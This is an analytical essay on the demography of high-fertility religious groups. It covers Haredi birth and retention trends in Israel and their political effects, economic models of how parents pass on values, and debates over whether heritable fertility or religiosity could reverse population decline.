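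The drop in Haredi home ownership from 69% to 66% in 2022–2023 came too late to explain the fall in births, because fertility had already levelled off in both series by then. Difficulty buying homes could still reduce births in the coming years, because Haredi couples expect to buy a flat around the time they marry.

The evidence on later marriage is mixed. The married share of Haredim aged 18 to 24 fell from 46% in 2014 to about 35% in 2024. But Cahaner and Malach find that Haredi women had their first child at an average age of 23.3 in both 2003 and 2023. Between 2003–2005 and 2021–2023, yearly births per 1,000 Haredi women fell from 329 to 304 at ages 20–24 and from 384 to 330 at ages 25–29. Since about nine in ten Haredim have married by their late twenties, the larger fall at 25–29 suggests that married couples are also waiting longer between children or stopping sooner.

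Fertility also varies between towns, from about 7.6 among Haredim in Afula and Arad to 3.4 in Tel Aviv. Modi'in Illit, where nearly everyone is Haredi, is near the top at 7.1. But living apart from other Israelis does not guarantee large families. Elad is almost as Haredi as Modi'in Illit, and its rate fell from 8.5 in 2002 to 5.2 in 2023, which Regev and Miletzky attribute to its Sephardic communities.

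### What the forecasts depend on

In its medium projection, the Central Bureau of Statistics put the Haredi share at 24.4% in 2050 and 32% in 2065. Newer forecasts are lower. Malach and colleagues expect 22% in 2050 and report that preliminary results from the bureau's update look similar. Regev and Miletzky expect between 18% and 23% in 2065, depending on Haredi fertility.

Both institutes take a position in the wider debate. Eli Paley, who founded the Institute for Strategy and Haredi Policy, objects in the report's foreword to people who use data to portray Haredim as a threat to the state. The Israel Democracy Institute's researchers want the state to draft Haredi men and to stop funding religious institutions that do not encourage enlistment. But their main disagreement about the forecast is over how fast the rest of Israel's population will grow. Regev and Miletzky assume that the non-Haredi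 Jewish population will keep growing by 1.49% a year and the Arab population by 2.34% until 2065. Malach and colleagues, criticising an earlier edition of the forecast, argue that growth among non-Haredi Jews has clearly slowed over the past decade, while Regev and Miletzky see no slowdown over the past three decades.

A third source supports the objection. The Taub Center, an independent social policy institute, reports in *Israel 2025* (2025) that births minus deaths added 1.2% to the Jewish population in 2025, down from 1.5% in 2016. This population includes Haredim and people whom the population registry does not classify by religion. If Haredim grow by 3.85%, the rest of this group can be growing by only about 0.7%. For Arabs, the rate has fallen to 1.6%. The last column of the table applies these two rates to Regev and Miletzky's Haredi numbers and leaves out migration.

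| Births per Haredi woman | Haredim in 2065 | Share, Regev and Miletzky | Share if others grow more slowly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.2 | 5.1 million | 23% | 28% |
| 5.8 | 4.7 million | 21% | 26% |
| 5.4 | 4.1 million | 19% | 24% |
| 5.0 | 3.8 million | 18% | 23% |

The growth of the rest of the population affects the Haredi share about as much as the whole range of Haredi birth rates in the forecast. If Haredi fertility falls to 5 children per woman while other groups also grow more slowly, the Haredi share in 2065 is the same 23% that Regev and Miletzky get with no fall in Haredi fertility. Emigration could raise the share further if mostly non-Haredi people leave. The Taub Center expected departures from Israel to exceed arrivals by 37,000 in 2025.

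The Taub Center also expects a much steeper fall in Haredi births. Based on how many children women in their twenties are having, it predicts that Haredi women will end up with 4.3 each, below every scenario in the table. It expects fertility to fall to about 1.7 among secular women and 2.3 among religious women by the end of the 2030s. Haredi women would then have about two and a half times as many children as secular women, compared with more than three times today. The prediction will be too low if women who delay births in their twenties have them in their thirties instead. But even with 4.3 children per woman and today's exit rate, the Haredi community would still nearly double each generation, with a growth factor of about 1.9.

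### Votes and coalitions

Births take about two decades to affect elections. More than half of Haredim are too young to vote, and Haredim make up only 9% or 10% of Israel's adults. The two parties that represent them in the Knesset, Israel's 120-seat parliament, are United Torah Judaism, whose voters are mostly of European descent, and the Sephardic party Shas. Cahaner and Malach's English summary, *Annual Statistical Report on Ultra-Orthodox (Haredi) Society in Israel 2025*, shows the two parties' combined share of the vote rising from 8.2% in 1992 to 14.1% in 2022.

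The 2022 result was well above the Haredi share of adults, partly because Shas also appealed to Sephardic Jews who were not Haredi. Many of these voters left Shas in the election of 27 October 2026. The party fell from 11 seats to 6, and its support in the wider Sephardic working class dropped by 37%, according to Al-Monitor's *Israeli ultra-Orthodox party thuds from kingmakers to election losers* (2026). United Torah Judaism won 7 seats, so the two parties together now hold 11% of the Knesset, close to the Haredi share of adults.

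Their influence has also depended on whether other parties needed them. Shas joined most governments, of the left and the right, in return for ministries and policy promises. In 2026 the outgoing coalition, which included both parties, won 53 seats. The opposition bloc won 48 and the Arab parties 19, according to Globes' *Count complete* (2026). Neither bloc had the 61 seats needed for a majority, but the 13 Haredi seats would have brought the opposition to 61. A party's bargaining power therefore does not always rise and fall with its vote.

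### The army and the schools

Israel drafts most young Jews but long exempted Haredi men. The exemption affected few people when the community was small. Haredim are now 23.5% of the 18-year-olds liable for service, a group that excludes Arab citizens, and are officially projected to reach 40% by 2050. The High Court ruled the exemptions illegal in 2024, but only 2,560 Haredi men joined the army that year. Tercatin, in *By 2050, almost one in four Israelis will be ultra-Orthodox, study indicates*, reports that about 80,000 Haredi men of draft age have not enlisted, while the army says it urgently needs 12,000 recruits. A bill to preserve most exemptions stalled before the 2026 election, according to the Israel Democracy Institute. The Haredi parties had hoped the election would let them force such a law through.

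The draft may also keep young men inside the community by making full-time study the safer choice for those with doubts. Ynetnews' *One in eight Israelis is Haredi; decline in birth rates continues* reports that the army has used payroll data to send out call-up orders, and that some Haredi men have responded by staying in yeshiva or working off the books.

Haredi schools now teach 27% of pupils in the Hebrew-language system, about twice the Haredi share of the population. Many Haredi boys learn few secular subjects, and only 16% take even one of the national school-leaving exams. Since 2014 the state has run Haredi schools that teach the core curriculum. Their share of Haredi primary pupils rose from 0.6% in 2014 to 7.8% in 2026, despite fierce opposition from prominent rabbis. Regev and Miletzky think money explains this growth better than a change of belief, since the state schools have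 steadier budgets and charge parents less.

Growth also makes public support for the community more expensive. Malach and colleagues calculate that if Israel already had its projected 2050 population mix, and each group behaved as it does now, the average household's net tax (taxes paid minus benefits and services received) would be about a quarter lower. A larger Haredi electorate can defend that support, but the rising cost gives other voters a stronger reason to cut it. If the 2003 allowance cuts did reduce births, further cuts could slow the community's growth.

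### Whether values inside the community are changing

Some habits have changed quickly. The share of Haredim who use the internet rose from 28% in 2008–2009 to 69% in recent surveys. Over roughly the same period, the share of girls who take at least one school-leaving exam rose from 31% to 77%. About 81% of Haredi women now have jobs, up from just over half in 2002.

The expectations placed on men have changed much less. Haredi men's employment rate rose only from 52% to 54% over the past decade. The number of yeshiva and kollel students grew by 83% between 2013 and 2023, much faster than the population, and Cahaner and Malach suggest that higher state support was the likely cause. Women's work pays for much of this study, so it can support the ideal of the male scholar even as it changes women's lives. Some men may be rethinking that ideal. Asaf Malchi of the Israel Democracy Institute has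 studied a group of "alternative yeshivas" whose students' views of job training and work are shifting.

Departures may also hide changes in belief. Cahaner and Malach report that most army recruits officially classed as Haredi no longer call themselves Haredi. If people tend to leave when their views change, the community can look stable across generations even though many who grew up in it think differently. The 13.5% who leave would then help preserve the community's values.

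That balance could still fail if leaving became common. Malach and colleagues think it unlikely that Haredim will adopt the work and education patterns of other Jews by 2050, because that would mean the breakup of Haredi society as it now exists. But they cite Menachem Friedman, who described such breakups in Eastern Europe and Palestine in the early twentieth century.

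## Models of parents' effort to pass on their values

To keep their communities' retention high, Amish and Haredi parents keep their children in separate schools, live near one another, and give up income that closer contact with outsiders would bring. The growth factor treats retention as a fixed rate, but how hard parents try to pass on their values may depend on what their neighbours believe. The economists Bisin and Verdier (2001) modelled that choice in *The Economics of Cultural Transmission and the Dynamics of Preferences*. Other economists have since used their model to forecast that religious groups with large families will reverse the decline of the world's population.

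### How a child acquires a value

In the simplest version, everyone holds one of two values, A or B, and each parent has one child. Parents first try to teach the child their own value. A-parents succeed with probability d and B-parents with probability e. A child whose parent fails copies an adult picked at random from the whole population, so the model combines vertical with oblique transmission. If A's share of the population is q, the probabilities are:

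child of an A-parent ends up with A = d + (1 − d) × q

child of a B-parent ends up with A = (1 − e) × q

Counting both kinds of family gives the change from one generation to the next:

change in A's share = q × (1 − q) × (d − e)

Value A gains share whenever its parents succeed in passing it on more often than B's do. If the success rates d and e never change, the value with the higher rate takes over completely, however small its lead. Bisin and Verdier (2023), in *Advances in the Economic Theory of Cultural Transmission*, note that biologists use an equation of the same form for natural selection, with a difference in fitness replacing d − e. Selection can therefore act on values even if all families are the same size, because successful teaching also leaves more successors who hold the value.

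### Why minorities try harder

Bisin and Verdier's main addition was to let parents choose d and e. They assume that parents have "imperfect empathy", meaning that parents care how their children's lives go but judge those lives by the parents' own preferences. For example, a devout father whose daughter is happily secular sees the services she misses as a loss and doesn't count her enjoyment of free Sunday mornings as a benefit. Parents therefore always prefer a child who shares their value. Bisin and Verdier call the strength of this preference "cultural intolerance", even when the preference is mild.

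Teaching takes time and money, and each further gain in the chance of success costs more than the last. Suppose that reaching a success rate of d costs d²/2. Parents then do best by choosing:

d = (1 − q) × intolerance of A-parents

e = q × intolerance of B-parents

The factor (1 − q) accounts for children who would pick up A without being taught it by their parents. If 90% of adults hold A, nine in ten children whose parents fail to teach them A will pick it up anyway, so teaching them changes little. If only 1% hold A, few children will pick it up unless their parents teach them. Bisin and Verdier call this cultural substitution, because the family substitutes for the rest of society. The table shows the result when both kinds of parent have an intolerance of 0.8.

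| A's share of adults | A-parents who succeed directly | B-parents who succeed directly | A-parents' children who end up with A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 79% | 1% | 79% |
| 10% | 72% | 8% | 75% |
| 25% | 60% | 20% | 70% |
| 50% | 40% | 40% | 70% |
| 75% | 20% | 60% | 80% |
| 90% | 8% | 72% | 91% |

With equal births and equal intolerance, A grows whenever it is below half and shrinks whenever it is above, so the two values settle at half each. When intolerance differs, A's stable share is its parents' intolerance divided by the sum of the two intolerances. If A-parents care twice as much as B-parents, A settles at two thirds. Neither value disappears as long as both kinds of parent care at all.

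The last column of the table gives A's retention rate, which falls as the group grows from a small minority and recovers once it is a majority. The rate is lowest, at 69%, when A has about 38% of the population. By then A's parents make less effort to pass on their values, but most of the adults their children might copy still hold B. Israel is not yet a good test of this, because as Haredim grew from 2.6% to 12.9% of the population, the factor (1 − q) fell by only about a tenth, and other changes could easily hide an effect of that size.

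Parents can also influence whom their children copy. In another version of the model, they choose both how much to teach at home and how far to restrict the child's neighbours, teachers and friends to people who share their value. Minority parents then do more of both. This version is closer to life in a Haredi town such as Modi'in Illit, where nearly all the adults a child meets are Haredi, regardless of the Haredi share of the national population.

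Whether minority values survive depends on whether families can teach them without outside help. Bisin and Verdier also consider a case in which teaching works only if someone from the wider society reinforces it. Parents in a very small group then gain little from trying, and a value held by less than a certain share of the population dies out.

Much of the effort is also wasted, because the two groups' efforts partly cancel out. When each group is half the population, 40% of parents in each pass on their value directly, but the groups' shares would stay the same if nobody tried. Each family still has a reason to teach, because its child is more likely to adopt the other value if it alone stops.

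With more than two values, the outcome depends on which differences parents mind most. The 2023 review describes a model by Wu and Zhang with left-wing, right-wing and moderate parents. If parents at each extreme mind the opposite extreme at least twice as much as they mind the centre, moderates disappear, because they have less to fear from a child who changes sides and so make less effort to teach their views. In other models, children take an average of their parents' view and society's, and the differences fade over time. Lasting diversity is therefore more likely for values that people adopt either fully or not at all, such as membership of a church, than for opinions that can blend.

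### Too many converts

The model predicts far too many converts to the Amish. When a group is tiny, majority parents barely try to teach their own value, so nearly all their children copy a random adult, and a few happen to copy a member of the group. In the table's example, when A has 10% of the population, more than half of its next generation comes from B families. If the majority averages 1.6 children per woman, a tiny group should gain about 0.8 converts per member in each generation, but the Amish gain almost none.

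Children don't copy adults at random, and some groups are much easier to join than others. *In The Grim Darkness of the Far Future, Are There Only Mormons?* projects the future of American religions from 2024 data and reports that Muslims convert to Evangelical Christianity at eight times the rate they convert to Catholicism. The two groups are about the same size, so random copying would give them about equal numbers of Muslim converts.

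The error affects forecasts of population growth. If converts to a high-fertility group also take on its family size, each one raises the country's birth rate, so a model that overestimates their number will also overestimate growth.

### Unequal and chosen family sizes

In the earlier model where a fixed fraction of children copied a parent, the value with the larger families kept climbing towards 100%. Bisin and Verdier show that chosen effort prevents this. Both values survive, and the one with the larger families ends up with the larger share. With the cost of teaching used above, A's share settles where:

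A's children per woman × d = B's children per woman × e

If group A has 6 children per woman, group B has 1.6, and both are equally intolerant, A's share of the population settles at 79%. Parents in A put less effort into passing on their value as it becomes common, while parents in B put in more as theirs becomes rare. A group's share can therefore level off because parents adjust their effort, as well as because members leave at a constant rate.

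Bisin and Verdier also let parents choose how many children to have. Parents want more children if each child is more likely to share their value. If parents' success at teaching their value is fixed, the majority has larger families, and whichever value starts far enough ahead usually takes over. If parents choose both the number of children and the effort they spend on each, there is again at least one stable mix of values. In Bisin and Verdier's worked example, minority parents have fewer children and put more effort into each.

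The Amish and Haredim are small minorities that put great effort into passing on their values and also have very large families. The model can allow for this if their members value children more to begin with, or if the community makes children cheaper to raise. The model can explain why a small group works hard to keep its children in the group, but these assumptions take the large families as given. Family size needs another explanation, such as a religious duty or the standing that parents gain.

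### A forecast that population decline will reverse

Galiani and Sosa (2025), in *Composition Beats Collapse*, challenge forecasts of a shrinking world population using a version of the model in which parents choose how many children to have and how much to teach them. They argue that a national average hides groups with different birth rates. If some groups have large families and most of the children stay in the group, those groups' share of the population grows, and the average birth rate eventually rises. They conclude that extinction is unlikely even if fertility stays below replacement in every country.

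Galiani and Sosa fitted the model to data on the United States and the world and ran it for ten generations, with mothers passing their group's identity and family size to their daughters. In the United States simulations, the total population fell when they divided Americans by race and rose when they divided them by religion. In the world simulation, the population became more religious and Muslims became the largest religious group. The researchers say they are not trying to forecast what will happen to particular groups.

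The two American results describe the same country, so they cannot both be right about the total. Part of the difference comes from the birth rates Galiani and Sosa used. For race, they used total fertility rates from 2023, when nearly every group was below replacement. Hispanic women, for example, had a rate of 1.95. For religion, they used completed fertility, the number of children that women past childbearing age have had. Those figures, such as 3.4 children for Mormons and 2.4 for Muslims, reflect births over the previous two decades or more, when rates were higher. The religious groups also differ more in both fertility and retention than the racial groups do, which makes selection stronger.

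Geruso and Spears (2026), in *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility*, sensibly prefer completed fertility for comparing generations, because yearly rates also change when women have children earlier or later. But completed fertility describes older women, and Galiani and Sosa's simulation depends on younger women having as many children. Their finding about religions' shares of the population is less affected. If births fall by the same proportion in every religion, the more fertile ones still gain share, though the total population may shrink.

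### Children per woman, after departures

Arenberg and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about growth, but their mathematics and Galiani and Sosa's are both consistent with the break-even condition described earlier, under which a group without converts grows in the long run only if it keeps more than about 2.1 children per woman. Converts reduce this threshold slightly. In Arenberg and colleagues' example with switching both ways, the threshold falls from one daughter per woman to 0.975, but the group keeps only 0.96. The population also shrinks in their examples where retention changes over time or depends on the group's share, as it does in Bisin and Verdier's model.

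The same can happen in Bisin and Verdier's own model, even though its assumptions about converts are generous. Suppose two equally intolerant groups have 2.3 and 1.6 children per woman. The larger-family group is above replacement and ends up with 59% of the population, but the average is then about 2.0 children per woman, so the population shrinks. For lasting growth, the more fertile group would need about 2.43 children per woman. Galiani and Sosa's claim applies only to a group that passes on its identity effectively, and this group does not pass it on well enough. It remains in dispute which real groups meet that condition and for how long.

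The Amish and Haredim easily replace themselves without converts, since more than five children per woman stay in the group. The projection of American religions gives Catholics 1.67 children per woman and 57% retention, so they keep only 0.95 children per woman, and without converts their next generation would be less than half the size of the present one. Mormons are closer to replacing themselves. They have 3.4 children per woman and need to keep about 62% of them. *Is the Church Replacing Itself?*, a post on a Mormon blog, estimated from data about ten years old that each generation was 91% of the size of the one before, not counting converts. American Muslims, at 2.4 children per woman, would need to keep about 88%.

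At present retention, Amish and Haredi fertility would have to fall to about 2.5 before both groups stopped growing. But together they number only about 1.7 million, and if they doubled every 22 years, they would need about 225 years to reach two billion. The economist Dean Spears says in Clearer Thinking's *How much does global population decline matter?* (2025) that the world's population might fall to roughly that size in 300 years if it adopted the American birth rate of 1.6. For these two groups to reverse the decline, today's rates would have to last seven or eight generations, or other groups would have to join them.

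### Whether high birth rates last

Spears and Michael Geruso, who both worked on the paper by Arenberg and colleagues, doubt that the high fertility rates will last. They make the case in a chapter of *After the Spike* (2025) called "Depopulation won't fix itself". According to a review in Reason, they argue that groups with high fertility today had higher fertility in the past, and that their fertility is falling like everyone else's.

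Spears told Clearer Thinking that, in every generation, children would have to stay in the group and those who stayed would have to keep having large families. Spears cited the French-speaking Catholics of Quebec as a case in which both conditions failed. Geruso's grandmother was one of roughly nine children, but Geruso has one brother and one child. The interviewer, Spencer Greenberg, objected that only one group in the world has to succeed. Spears agreed that this could not be ruled out, but thought it unlikely.

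Spears and Geruso also point out that in 26 countries, the average number of children women have over their lifetimes has at some point fallen below 1.9, and it has not returned to two in any of them. This is good evidence against a quick recovery from new policies or a change of mood, but weak evidence against selection. Most of these declines are only a generation or two old, so we should expect no recovery yet even if selection will eventually raise birth rates. In the earlier two-group example, group A had six children per woman and still made up just 1% of the population after two generations, too little to raise the national average noticeably.

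Evidence on birth rates within groups is more informative, because the results of simulations such as Galiani and Sosa's depend on those rates staying stable. *Understanding Latin America's Fertility Decline* separates the fall in fertility between 2000 and 2022 into changes in the birth rates of groups defined by age and education, and changes in the size of those groups. Most of the fall came from lower birth rates within groups, especially among younger and less educated women. A forecast made in 2000 that held each group's birth rate fixed would have missed most of the change within a single generation.

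Religions have changed in the same way. *From Empty Pews to Empty Cradles* studies thirteen European countries from 1960 to 2000, when fertility in Europe's Catholic countries fell to about 1.3 children per woman. Catholic teaching was the same everywhere, but church attendance and the services the church provided, such as schooling and health care, varied between countries and over time. The study treats religion as affecting births partly through norms and partly through these services, which can reduce the cost of raising children. On that account, a Catholic population can keep its name and doctrine while losing much of what supported its large families, and measuring retention by what people call themselves would miss that loss.

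Some strict religious groups have kept their high fertility better than others. Hutterite fertility roughly halved even though almost all children stayed in the group. Haredi fertility has fallen from 7.3 to 6.2 since the early 2000s, and at that pace, in another seventy years it would be close to the level where the population stops growing. But the Amish still average about six children, and the strictest Amish churches average more. Arenberg and colleagues could not detect such exceptions because the surveys they use divide whole countries into a few large groups. Only about one American in 800 is Amish, so Amish births hardly affect the average for religious women.

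There is little sign of selection in past changes in overall birth rates. Arenberg and colleagues cite the economist Tom Vogl's finding that the transmission of family size from parents to children has had only a small effect on total fertility. The effect could grow as differences between families increase. Kolk, Cownden and Enquist, in *Correlations in fertility across generations*, report that the link between parents' and children's fertility has strengthened over time. Some forecasts that treat family size as heritable predict a recovery this century. *How Long Will Population Fall?* cites one in which world fertility in 2100 is 2.21 children per woman instead of 1.82.

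Kolk and colleagues also describe how low fertility could last despite such a link. In their model, new ways of life keep appearing, some with small families, and people raised in larger families adopt them. Selection favours whoever resists the latest one, but another may arrive before the resisters become numerous. The forecast for a group like the Amish then depends less on its present birth rate than on whether it can keep rejecting new ways of life as they appear.

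## When inherited dispositions spread along with a culture

A group that rejects new ways of life needs members willing to keep to the old ways, and parents may pass on that willingness through their genes as well as their teaching. If genes make some people more likely to stay religious, large religious families will spread those genes. In *Religion, Fertility and Genes* (2011), the Cambridge economist Robert Rowthorn modelled this process and concluded that the genes could eventually reach nearly everyone, including people who are not religious.

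### Rowthorn's model

In the model, culture alone determines family size. Religious people have more children because their community encourages it, and people who leave have families of the usual secular size. A single gene comes in two versions. People with one version, called carriers here, are more likely than others to stay religious if they grew up religious, and to convert if they did not, but many carriers are secular. People marry within their own group, and a child whose parents have different versions is equally likely to inherit either.

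*Model predicts 'religiosity gene' will dominate society* (2011), an article on the science news site PhysOrg, cites survey data from 82 countries in which adults who attended services more than once a week had 2.5 children on average, while those who never attended had 1.67. The example below uses that ratio of 1.5, invents the rates of leaving, and assumes no converts.

In a hypothetical population of 200 religious and 800 secular adults, half of each group are carriers. Religious adults have 1.5 children each and secular adults have one, so 150 of the 300 religious children are carriers. If 20% of the carriers and 40% of the others leave the religion, 30 carriers and 60 non-carriers become secular. Of the 210 who remain religious, 57% are carriers. Carriers still make up half of the whole population, because leaving a religion does not change anyone's genes. Their share starts to rise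 a generation later, when the religious group again has larger families and a higher proportion of its members are carriers.

| Generation | Religious share of population | Carriers in whole population | Carriers among secular people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 19% | 50% | 48% |
| 5 | 20% | 55% | 49% |
| 10 | 25% | 69% | 60% |
| 20 | 36% | 91% | 87% |
| 30 | 39% | 98% | 97% |

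The gene spreads only because more of its carriers' descendants stay in the religious group, which has large families. The gene itself does not affect family size. Within the religious group, the number of carriers grows by a factor of 1.2 each generation (1.5 × 0.8), while the number of non-carriers falls by a tenth. Non-carriers survive mainly in the secular group. Rowthorn describes the gene as hitchhiking on a cultural practice.

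At first, people who leave the religious group slightly lower the proportion of carriers in the secular population, because non-carriers are more likely to leave. But after enough generations, nearly everyone in the religious group is a carrier, as are nearly all those who leave. Rowthorn told PhysOrg that the high-fertility group is then "constantly sending migrants into the low-fertility secular population".

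The gene can therefore spread even while the religion declines. In the example, if 30% of carriers and 50% of non-carriers leave the religion, the religious share falls from 20% to 9% in ten generations, but carriers rise from 50% to 62% of the population. After twenty generations, carriers are 75% of the population, and the religious share is still 9%. If 40% of carriers left instead, the religious group would slowly die out, and the gene would stop spreading. Rowthorn's model avoids this by allowing conversion, so some secular carriers return to religion in every generation.

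PhysOrg reports that in Rowthorn's model, a wide gap in birth rates could noticeably change the population's genes within a few generations. In the first example, the change starts slowly. If a generation lasts 30 years, carriers make up 55% of the population after 150 years, 69% after 300 and 91% after 600.

Rowthorn could only speculate about how the disposition would affect people who are not religious, but earlier research links it to conservatism, obedience to authority and a liking for ritual. A secular society of carriers might be more deferential than today's, but the model does not predict whom people would obey or which rituals they would keep. Spreading a disposition therefore selects for values less specifically than spreading a creed does.

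### Mixed marriages

Creanza, Fogarty and Feldman's model of mixed couples is more general than Rowthorn's. It includes two traits, and people can inherit either one through genes or upbringing. Creanza and colleagues apply it to religious belief and a second trait that can affect how many children believers have and how strongly people prefer a partner of the same belief.

If everyone marries within their group, and believers with the second trait have slightly more children than other believers, the second trait reaches everyone while belief and unbelief both persist, as in Rowthorn's result. The trait does not have to be genetic or make people more religious. A habit of deference that children learn at home could spread in the same way.

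Mixed marriages can reverse the result. Creanza and colleagues cite surveys in which between 62% and 91% of marriages were within the religious group. In one of their runs, 73% of people with the religious version of the gene insisted on a partner of the same belief, compared with 94% of people with the other version. Only about 30% of children from mixed couples started out religious. Believers had 12% higher reproductive success whichever version they carried, but the religious version still died out, probably because its carriers married outside their group more often. More of their children therefore ended up secular, and secular people had smaller families.

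When Creanza and colleagues cut the reproductive advantage of believers without the religious version to 11%, both versions survived. About 82% of the population then had the religious version, and 65% were religious. A difference of one percentage point decided whether the disposition vanished or became common. Creanza and colleagues criticise Rowthorn for always assuming that people marry within their group, although one table in Rowthorn's paper includes mixed couples.

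### How much a disposition affects who stays

Rowthorn's single gene stands for many genes, each probably with a tiny effect. No single version would then sweep through the population as in the table, but the average disposition could still shift. The speed of the shift depends on heritability, the share of the differences between people in a population that genetic differences account for. Varsity's *Evolving towards God?* reports that genes contribute about 40% of a person's inclination to believe in God. If this figure is a heritability estimate, it describes differences between people, not how much of any one person's faith comes from their genes.

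Heritability also changes with age and setting. Varsity cites research from 2005 which found that genes matter more for religiousness in adulthood, while the influence of parents' religion fades. Amish people decide on baptism in their late teens or early twenties, perhaps before genetic differences have their full effect. Temperament can also make little difference where nearly everyone stays. The Andy Weaver Amish keep 97% of their children. Even if half of the children were non-carriers and every leaver came from that half, only 6% of non-carriers would leave. The gap between non-carriers and carriers would then be 6 points, compared with 20 in the example above. This kind of selection is therefore weakest in the strict groups with the largest families, unless their retention falls.

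Rowthorn's result also requires religious people to keep having more children for many generations. The difference in births could last even if both groups have fewer children, as religious and non-religious American women did in Arenberg and colleagues' figures. If the difference disappeared, the gene would stop spreading, but nothing in the model would push it back to its old level. The religious share of the population, however, would start to fall towards the level that the rates of leaving and conversion alone would support. After a few centuries of larger religious families, the gene could therefore remain more common than before even once the religion had stopped growing.

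### When family size is itself partly inherited

Genes could also affect family size directly, for example through personality, physical fertility or the wish for children. The forecast mentioned earlier of 2.21 children per woman in 2100, instead of 1.82, depends on this idea (Collins and Page, 2019, *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely in the foreseeable future*).

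Most evidence on the heritability of family size comes from studies of twins and other relatives. If identical twins resemble each other in family size more than fraternal twins do, researchers attribute the extra resemblance to genes. Estimates for modern populations are mostly between 0.2 and 0.4, and Collins and Page use 0.3. Among Danish women born between 1870 and 1910, heritability was near zero before birth rates began to fall, then rose to as much as 0.4 or 0.5 during the decline. Collins and Page suggest that selection had already removed most of the genetic differences that mattered under the old conditions. Contraception and new preferences may then have made other genetic differences matter.

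The United Nations' projections assume that once a country's birth rate has fallen, it will vary around a long-term average. Collins and Page replace that assumption with an equation that animal breeders use:

rise in fertility per generation = heritability × (average size of the family a child grows up in − average children per woman)

The first average is larger whenever families differ in size, because a family of six contributes six children to it and a childless woman contributes none. Collins and Page assume that family sizes follow a Poisson distribution, a standard pattern for random counts, which makes the gap between the two averages exactly one child, whatever the birth rate. With a heritability of 0.3, fertility then rises by 0.3 children per generation, or 0.05 every five years, without limit. A population that starts at 1.6 children per woman reaches 2.45 after 85 years, almost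 exactly the forecast for Europe in 2100 (2.46). Collins and Page forecast a world population of 12.4 billion in 2100, compared with 11.3 billion without inherited fertility.

Arenberg and colleagues object that fertility in this model always rises after a country completes its fertility decline, but fertility in developed countries did not rise over the previous half century. By the same arithmetic, it should have risen by half a child in that time. The equation may describe a real upward push that other changes have been strong enough to hide.

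Collins and Page accept that new ways of life, such as virtual reality that people prefer to ordinary company, could delay the recovery. But they argue that the known causes of low fertility have already had nearly all their effect in rich countries. Few children die, couples can control their births, and almost as many women as men have jobs. A further fall would need a new kind of cause that also reduced births among people who still have large families.

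The forecast also holds only if the same genes keep affecting how many children people have. Collins and Page cite one study in which the same genetic influences affected people's numbers of children and grandchildren, which supports this assumption for one further generation. They also cite evidence from six countries that the relevant genes may differ from place to place. If which genes matter also changes over time, selection in one century could favour dispositions that don't affect how many children people have in the next.

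### Mothers and daughters in 40 countries

Vogl (2020), in *Intergenerational Associations and the Fertility Transition*, measured the effect directly and found it weaker. The study used surveys in which nearly a million women in 40 developing countries listed their own children and their siblings. Among Bolivian women born in 1945–1954, the number of siblings had no relation to the number of children they had by age 25. Among those born in 1975–1983, each additional sibling was associated with 0.08 more children by that age. In some older cohorts, mainly in Africa, women from large families had fewer children than other women.

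Vogl attributes this to schooling. Before birth rates fell, better-off and more educated parents had the most children. Their daughters went to school for longer, and educated women were the first to have small families when these became common. So daughters from the largest families had small families themselves. A generation later, less educated parents had the most children, and their daughters had less schooling and larger families. In Bolivia, this change accounts for more than half of the growing resemblance in family size between mothers and daughters.

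The finding is a problem for both genetic arguments. Some of the resemblance that looks like inherited fertility depends on schooling, which a government can change. And the families with the most children in one generation can be among those with the fewest in the next, whereas Rowthorn's model assumes that the same group keeps having more children than others.

Vogl also calculated how much average fertility rises because women from large families make up more of the next generation. The effect is close to zero where birth rates are high and averages 4% in populations with fewer than three children per woman. At 2.5 children per woman, that is 0.1 children, a third of the rise that Collins and Page assume. The effect might be larger in rich countries, where some studies report a growing resemblance between parents and children in family size. But *Is the Family Size of Parents and Children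 Still Related?* finds that the link has weakened in France. After allowing for social and economic differences, it was only half as strong among women born in the 1960s as in the generation born in the late 1920s.

### Inherited preferences and new ways of life

Kolk and colleagues focus on new ways of life, which Collins and Page's equation leaves out. In their two models, the way of life people would prefer can differ from the one they lead. At the start, 80% of people would prefer a life with few children, but they have large families because they have never seen an alternative. When the first small families appear, the idea spreads quickly to people who already have the preference, and birth rates soon fall.

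In the first model, children reliably inherit their parents' preference. The minority who prefer large families then outbreed the rest, and fertility recovers, though not necessarily to replacement level, as Arenberg and colleagues point out. In the second model, people have several preferences that affect their family size, and these can differ from their parents'. This allows new ways of life to keep birth rates low, provided, as Colleran notes, that new ones keep arriving at a high rate. For instance, a disposition that kept a family's birth rate high despite contraception might not keep it high when people spend many years in education.

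### Generations needed for a genetic effect

The breeders' equation also gives a rough speed for Rowthorn's process when many genes are involved. Suppose that the more religious half of a population has 2.5 children per woman and the other half has 1.67, that the disposition follows a bell curve, and that its heritability is 0.4. The average disposition then shifts by about 0.06 standard deviations per generation. A shift of one standard deviation, which would put today's average person at about the 16th percentile, would take about 16 generations, or nearly 500 years. This estimate is probably too fast, because it assumes that disposition alone determines who is religious. The survey figures also pool many countries, and poorer countries tend to have both more religious people and larger families.

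Fertility could respond sooner. At Collins and Page's rate, a country with 1.6 children per woman would return to replacement level in less than two generations. If Vogl's 4% were repeated in every generation, it would take about seven. Collins and Richards (2013), in *Evolution, Fertility and the Ageing Population*, found that fertility usually recovered to above replacement within a few generations, even when genetic differences were fairly small. All these figures assume that nothing else changes.

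Culture has often changed much more in one generation. The share of Americans who call themselves religious fell by 14 percentage points in 31 years, and Litvak Haredi families doubled in size in 45 years. Colleran explains that culture can change faster because a teacher or a prominent person can influence many people at once, while genes pass only from parents to their own children. In one model Colleran reviews, a preference for small families spreads even against strong natural selection, as long as people learn enough from their peers and feel little pressure to conform to the old norm.

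In another model from the same review, new norms do not bring birth rates down where people learn little from their peers. Colleran mentions traditional Anabaptists as an example of an isolated group with high fertility. Their isolation gives slow genetic selection more time to act, but that isolation depends on rules about schooling, work and technology that a church can relax within a few years.

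## How low-fertility secular and liberal values spread

In the early 1970s, over 90% of Finns belonged to a church or other religious body. By 2020, 30% had no religion, even though Finns without a religion have smaller families than church members. Similar changes took place across Europe, the Americas and Australia. Births alone should have made secular people rarer in all these places, but people left religion faster than larger religious families could replace them.

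### The gap in family size

Kolk and Saarela (2024), in *Religion and Fertility*, used Finnish population registers, which record each person's religion every year, to count the children of everyone born between 1956 and 1975 who lived in Finland from age 15 to 45. Women in the Lutheran state church had 2.00 children on average, and women with no religion had 1.63. For men, the figures were 1.77 and 1.55. By comparison, Amish women have over four more children than other American women.

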